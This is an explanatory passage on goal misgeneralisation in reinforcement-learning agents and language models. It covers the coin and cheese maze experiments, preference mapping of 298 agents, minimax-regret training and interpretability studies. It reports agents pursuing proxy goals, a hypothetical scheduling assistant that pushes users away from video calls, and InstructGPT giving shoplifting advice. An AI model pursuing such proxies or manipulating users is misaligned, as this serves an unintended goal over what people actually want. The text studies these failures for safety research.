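In the coin experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels. When they moved the coin, the agents generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure. In a replication by Shah and colleagues, spreading the coins over the last 20% of each level was enough for agents to find coins anywhere. Making the coin invisible barely changed the original agent's reward, which is further evidence that it had been reaching coins by accident.

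"Go right" and "go to the end wall" both fit these results, so Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could walk through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept going right every time. But its value estimates were highest just before the wall, and seeing a coin did not discernibly change them. The agent's policy and value function had learned different proxies, so a designer who inspected only the value estimates would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

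Other agents failed in similar ways. The first three examples below come from Langosco and colleagues and the last two from Shah and colleagues:

| Training | Changed situation | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Find cheese, always in the top-right corner of a maze | Cheese anywhere | Went to the corner |
| Find a yellow line | A yellow gem and a red line | Chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials |
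| Open chests with keys, with twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected every key before opening the last chests |
| Collect apples and dodge monsters for 25 steps | 200 steps, with most monsters gone after the first 25 | Kept collecting shields instead of apples |
| Work out sums with two unknowns, asking the user for their values | Sums with no unknowns | Asked questions such as "What's 6?" |

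The last agent was Gopher, a language model that had learned the task from ten examples in its prompt, without reinforcement learning. In the monster game, the agent itself caused the change by destroying the monsters, and training on 100-step episodes fixed the problem. Shah and colleagues designed many of their examples to produce failures, so the examples don't show how often agents learn a wrong goal in practice.

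### Preferences of 298 agents

A single test shows only which of two features an agent prefers. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) mapped the preferences of 298 agents. Each agent learned to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, in randomly generated 8 × 8 mazes. Twelve agents trained on one goal each, and another 96 trained on one goal and then a second. The remaining 190 had one or two stages of training that included a distractor, an object that earned no reward.

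The researchers then put two objects in each maze and recorded which one the agent reached first, if either. They used 24 objects, some with colours or shapes that had never been part of a goal, which made 276 pairs. Each agent attempted 100 mazes per pair.

Nothing in the training required an agent's choices to be consistent. To test whether they were, Brown and Young used the Elo system, which rates chess players. Each object gets a score $V$, and the agent chooses A over B with probability

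$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(V_A - V_B)/400}}$$

If one object scores 100 points higher than another, the agent has about a 64% probability of choosing it. If an agent preferred crosses to rings, rings to diamonds and diamonds to crosses, no set of scores would fit its choices. The researchers fitted each agent's scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object it would prefer in the rest. Excluding near-ties, the predictions were correct for 89.73% of the held-out pairs. The agents therefore had fairly coherent preferences, even between objects they had never seen in training.

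Among agents trained on a single goal, shape generally influenced these preferences more than colour. Crosses had the strongest effect and black had the weakest, perhaps because the maze walls were also black. But this depended on the goal. An agent trained on red crosses strongly preferred crosses to red objects of other shapes, while for one trained on red diamonds, colour mattered much more than shape.

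Agents also kept preferences from earlier training. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still valued blue objects and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature, and the agent developed a weaker preference for the new one. For example, an agent trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses came to value red more, but valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on red crosses. Reversing the order of the goals could therefore change the final preferences considerably, though the researchers saw no strong order effects when the goals had no feature in common.

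The agent in the table above favoured colour, choosing the yellow gem over the red line, so the preference for shape is not general. The two experiments used different networks and objects. A designer therefore has to test each network rather than assume it will favour shape.

### Predicting preferences from the training history

Brown and Young also tried to predict preferences without testing the agent. Their method, latent policy gradients, replaces a network of 4.8 million parameters with ten adjustable weights $w$, as many as there are colours and shapes. It works as follows:

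1. Describe an object by a list $\phi$, with a 1 for each feature it has and a 0 for the others. Its value to the agent is $v = \phi \cdot Sw$, where the matrix $S$ represents how readily the network learns to value each feature and how much it confuses one feature with another.
2. Convert the value into the probability that the agent reaches the object at all, $p = e^v/(1+e^v)$.
3. Simulate the first training stage by adjusting $w$ to increase $p + \tau h(p)$. The entropy $h(p)$ is largest when $p$ is 0.5, so this term keeps the simulated agent from becoming perfectly reliable.
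4. Simulate the next stage in the same way, starting from the weights that the previous stage produced.
5. Predict the choice between objects $a$ and $b$. The probability of reaching $a$ first is $e^{v_a}/(e^{v_a}+e^{v_b}+1)$, where the 1 stands for reaching neither.

The matrix $S$, the number $\tau$ and a starting value for the weights are the same for every agent. Together they contain 57 numbers, which the researchers fitted to the observed choices.

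Without a distractor, the gradient in step 3 is

$$(1-\tau v)\,p\,(1-p)\,S^{\top}\phi$$

It is zero when $v = 1/\tau$, so each stage moves the goal's value to $1/\tau$ and then stops. If the network doesn't confuse features, $S$ has one strength per feature, and the change in value is divided between the goal's features in proportion to the squares of their strengths.

Suppose crosses have a strength of 3, red has a strength of 2, $1/\tau$ is 1.3 and all weights start at zero. Training on red crosses divides the 1.3 in the ratio 9 to 4, which gives crosses a value of 0.9 and red 0.4. The agent then prefers a blue cross, worth 0.9, to a red ring, worth 0.4.

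Adding diamonds, also with a strength of 2, shows what a second stage does:

| Training | Value of crosses | Value of red | Value of diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red crosses only | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Red diamonds, then red crosses | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Red crosses, then red diamonds | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.45 |

In the second row, the first stage gives red and diamonds a value of 0.65 each. A red cross is therefore already worth 0.65 when the second stage begins, and training adds only the remaining 0.65. Crosses end up with half the value they would have had without the first stage, while diamonds keep their value. Reversing the order of the stages doubles the value of crosses.

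The fitted model predicted the preferred object in 87.71% of pairs, or 79.03% excluding episodes in which the agent reached neither object. The lower figure is probably the fairer comparison with the Elo scores' 89.73%, because those scores also compare only the two objects. The Elo scores had the advantage of using the same agent's other choices, while latent policy gradients used only its training history. The model also predicted the choices of agents with two training stages fairly well when fitted only to agents with one.

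A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, with 87.10%. A version that used only the last stage scored 77.28%. For these agents, the goals they had trained on mattered much more than the order, though order had a large effect in some cases. Brown and Young used one type of network and trained each agent only once, so differences between agents may partly reflect chance.

### Training on the situations with the most regret

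If a designer can produce situations that separate the purpose from a proxy, the agent can also train on them. But the designer may not know which situations these are, and if they are rare, they hardly affect the average return. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* proposes a different objective. The regret of a policy $\pi$ in a level $\theta$, such as one particular corridor, is the return it gives up compared with the best policy for that level:

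$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

Minimax expected regret means choosing the policy whose largest regret in any level is as small as possible. Standard training maximises expected return over a fixed mix of levels.

Suppose the door is on the right in 99% of training corridors and on the left in 1%, and the best possible return in each corridor is 1:

| Policy | Return, door on the right | Return, door on the left | Average in training | Largest regret |
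|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight to the door | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Look both ways, then go to the door | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Go right | 1 | 0 | 0.99 | 1 |

Going straight to the door is best by either measure, but training rarely finds the exact optimum. If training can stop anywhere within 0.02 of the best average return, it could produce any of these policies, and going right has a higher average return than looking both ways. Minimax regret with the same tolerance rules out going right.

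Maximising the worst return would be less reliable than minimising the worst regret. If one corridor has a bricked-up door, every policy earns 0 there, so every policy has the same worst return. Every policy also has 0 regret in that corridor, because none could have done better, so the choice of policy still depends on the other corridors.

The paper proves two theorems about this difference. Let $\alpha$ be the share of training levels that distinguish the proxy from the true goal, meaning levels where pursuing the proxy can lower the return by more than some amount $C$. Let $\beta$ be the share of such levels after deployment, and suppose all returns lie between 0 and 1. One theorem shows that if $\alpha$ is at most the training tolerance $\varepsilon$, some policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best average return in training but pursues the proxy after deployment, where it loses more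 than $\beta C$. The theorem doesn't establish how likely training is to find that policy.

By contrast, any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax optimum loses at most $\varepsilon$ on average after deployment, whatever the mix of levels. A policy that can see which level it is in could act optimally in each one, so the lowest achievable maximum regret is zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in every level, and therefore on average.

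The designer doesn't have to know the proxy in advance, but must be able to train on levels that distinguish it from the intended goal, and the reward must be correct on those levels. An error in the reward for a rare situation could be especially harmful, because this kind of training would concentrate on that situation.

In practice, a program called the adversary looks for levels where the agent has high regret, and the agent trains on those. Two versions were tested in three grid worlds. One keeps the highest-regret levels it has sampled and replays them. The other, ACCEL, also makes small changes to these levels to create new ones.

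With standard training, agents pursued the proxy until the share of levels that distinguished it from the true goal reached about 10% in two of the worlds and about 1% in the third. In a maze where the cheese was usually in one corner, every regret-based method trained agents to pursue the true goal when only 1% of levels had the cheese elsewhere. ACCEL, one of these methods, did so in all three worlds when given the exact regret, even if only one level in 100,000 distinguished the proxy from the true goal.

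Current methods still failed in some cases:

- When distinguishing levels were very rare, the adversary might not find enough of them. If they never occurred, it had nothing to replay, although ACCEL could succeed if its changes were able to create them.
- The exact regret is usually unknown. A practical method estimates it as the best return the agent has ever achieved in a level minus its current average. In the world with keys and chests, agents seldom did well by chance when chests were scarce, so this estimate missed much of their regret. ACCEL then did worse than standard training.

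### From mazes to language models

The mazes show that a correct reward can leave the goal undetermined, regardless of the network's size. Brown and Young chose to train in stages because developers also train large models in stages, first on text, then on human feedback, then on problems with checkable answers. Early goals might persist through such training too, but experiments on agents that start from random weights and learn two goals are weak evidence of how strong the effect would be.

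Nobody can list everything that stays constant while a language model trains, whereas a maze designer can list every colour and shape in the maze. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned to arrange meetings before the COVID-19 pandemic, when its user always liked to meet in restaurants. During the pandemic, it might keep booking restaurants and try to talk the user out of video calls.

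It can also be hard to establish that the reward was correct. OpenAI's InstructGPT, a language model trained on human preferences, gave detailed advice on shoplifting. It might have learned to be informative about any question, when its designers wanted this only for harmless ones. But the people who compared its answers were told to put helpfulness first, so they may have rewarded such advice.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, ran separating tests on GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI. They prompted the model to reach a goal square in a grid. When a key opened a door on the way, the model always fetched the key. When they removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. Another grid had two equally short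 routes, one with a useless key on it. The model collected that key in 67.3% of runs.

The researchers suggest that the model associates keys with progress because of the text about games in its training data. If so, a designer testing a language model has to consider associations from that text as well as features that coincided with reward.

Even a competent agent's past behaviour may not determine what it will do next. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a medical AI that knows exactly how well two treatments work for its usual patients, but then has to treat people who also take a drug that changes their blood pressure. The researchers construct two sets of beliefs about how blood pressure affects the treatments that both fit all the earlier data. Under one, treatment 1 works for 80% of the new patients and treatment 0 for 20%.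 Under the other, treatment 1 works for 40% and treatment 0 for 80%.

The AI pursues the same outcome in both cases but would choose opposite treatments. A tester could therefore mistake a wrong belief for a wrong goal. Bellot and colleagues also derive conditions under which past behaviour rules out some choices, so such data can still be useful for safety.

### Reading the network's internals

Looking inside a network can help distinguish between explanations that fit the same behaviour. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined an agent that had trained with cheese near the top-right corner. In about 5,000 new mazes, they looked at the square where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. The agent didn't always choose the corner. Using three measures of distance, they could predict with 82.4% accuracy whether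 it would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. The agent seemed to have at least two goals, and being close to the cheese made it more likely to go there.

Mini and colleagues found 11 channels, out of 128 about halfway through the network, that tracked the position of the cheese. They replaced the activity in these channels with activity from another maze. If the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the agent's most likely move at the split changed in 40% of cases, compared with 11% if the cheese was in the same place. Raising one of the 32,768 activations at this stage of the network often sent the agent to a place the researchers had chosen.

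These experiments show, as the behavioural tests couldn't, that an agent that walks past the cheese may still represent the cheese's location, and that changing this representation can change where the agent goes. But moving the actual cheese redirected the agent more reliably than editing all 11 channels, which suggests that other parts of the network also track the cheese's location.

Arghal and colleagues used a similar approach to separate wrong beliefs from wrong goals. They trained a small network to reconstruct the grid from GPT-OSS-20B's internal activity. The reconstructed maps were blurry, but they usually placed the model and its goal close to their true positions. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid would have been right on the reconstructed map. Many of the model's mistakes may therefore have come from an inaccurate representation of the grid rather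 than a different goal. Some of these matches could be coincidence, since the model's moves fit the real grid better overall than they fit the maps.

The researchers could read this information from a single layer, but the model's moves changed only when they edited all layers at once. So decoding a map or a goal from a network's activity doesn't by itself show that the network uses it to choose its actions.
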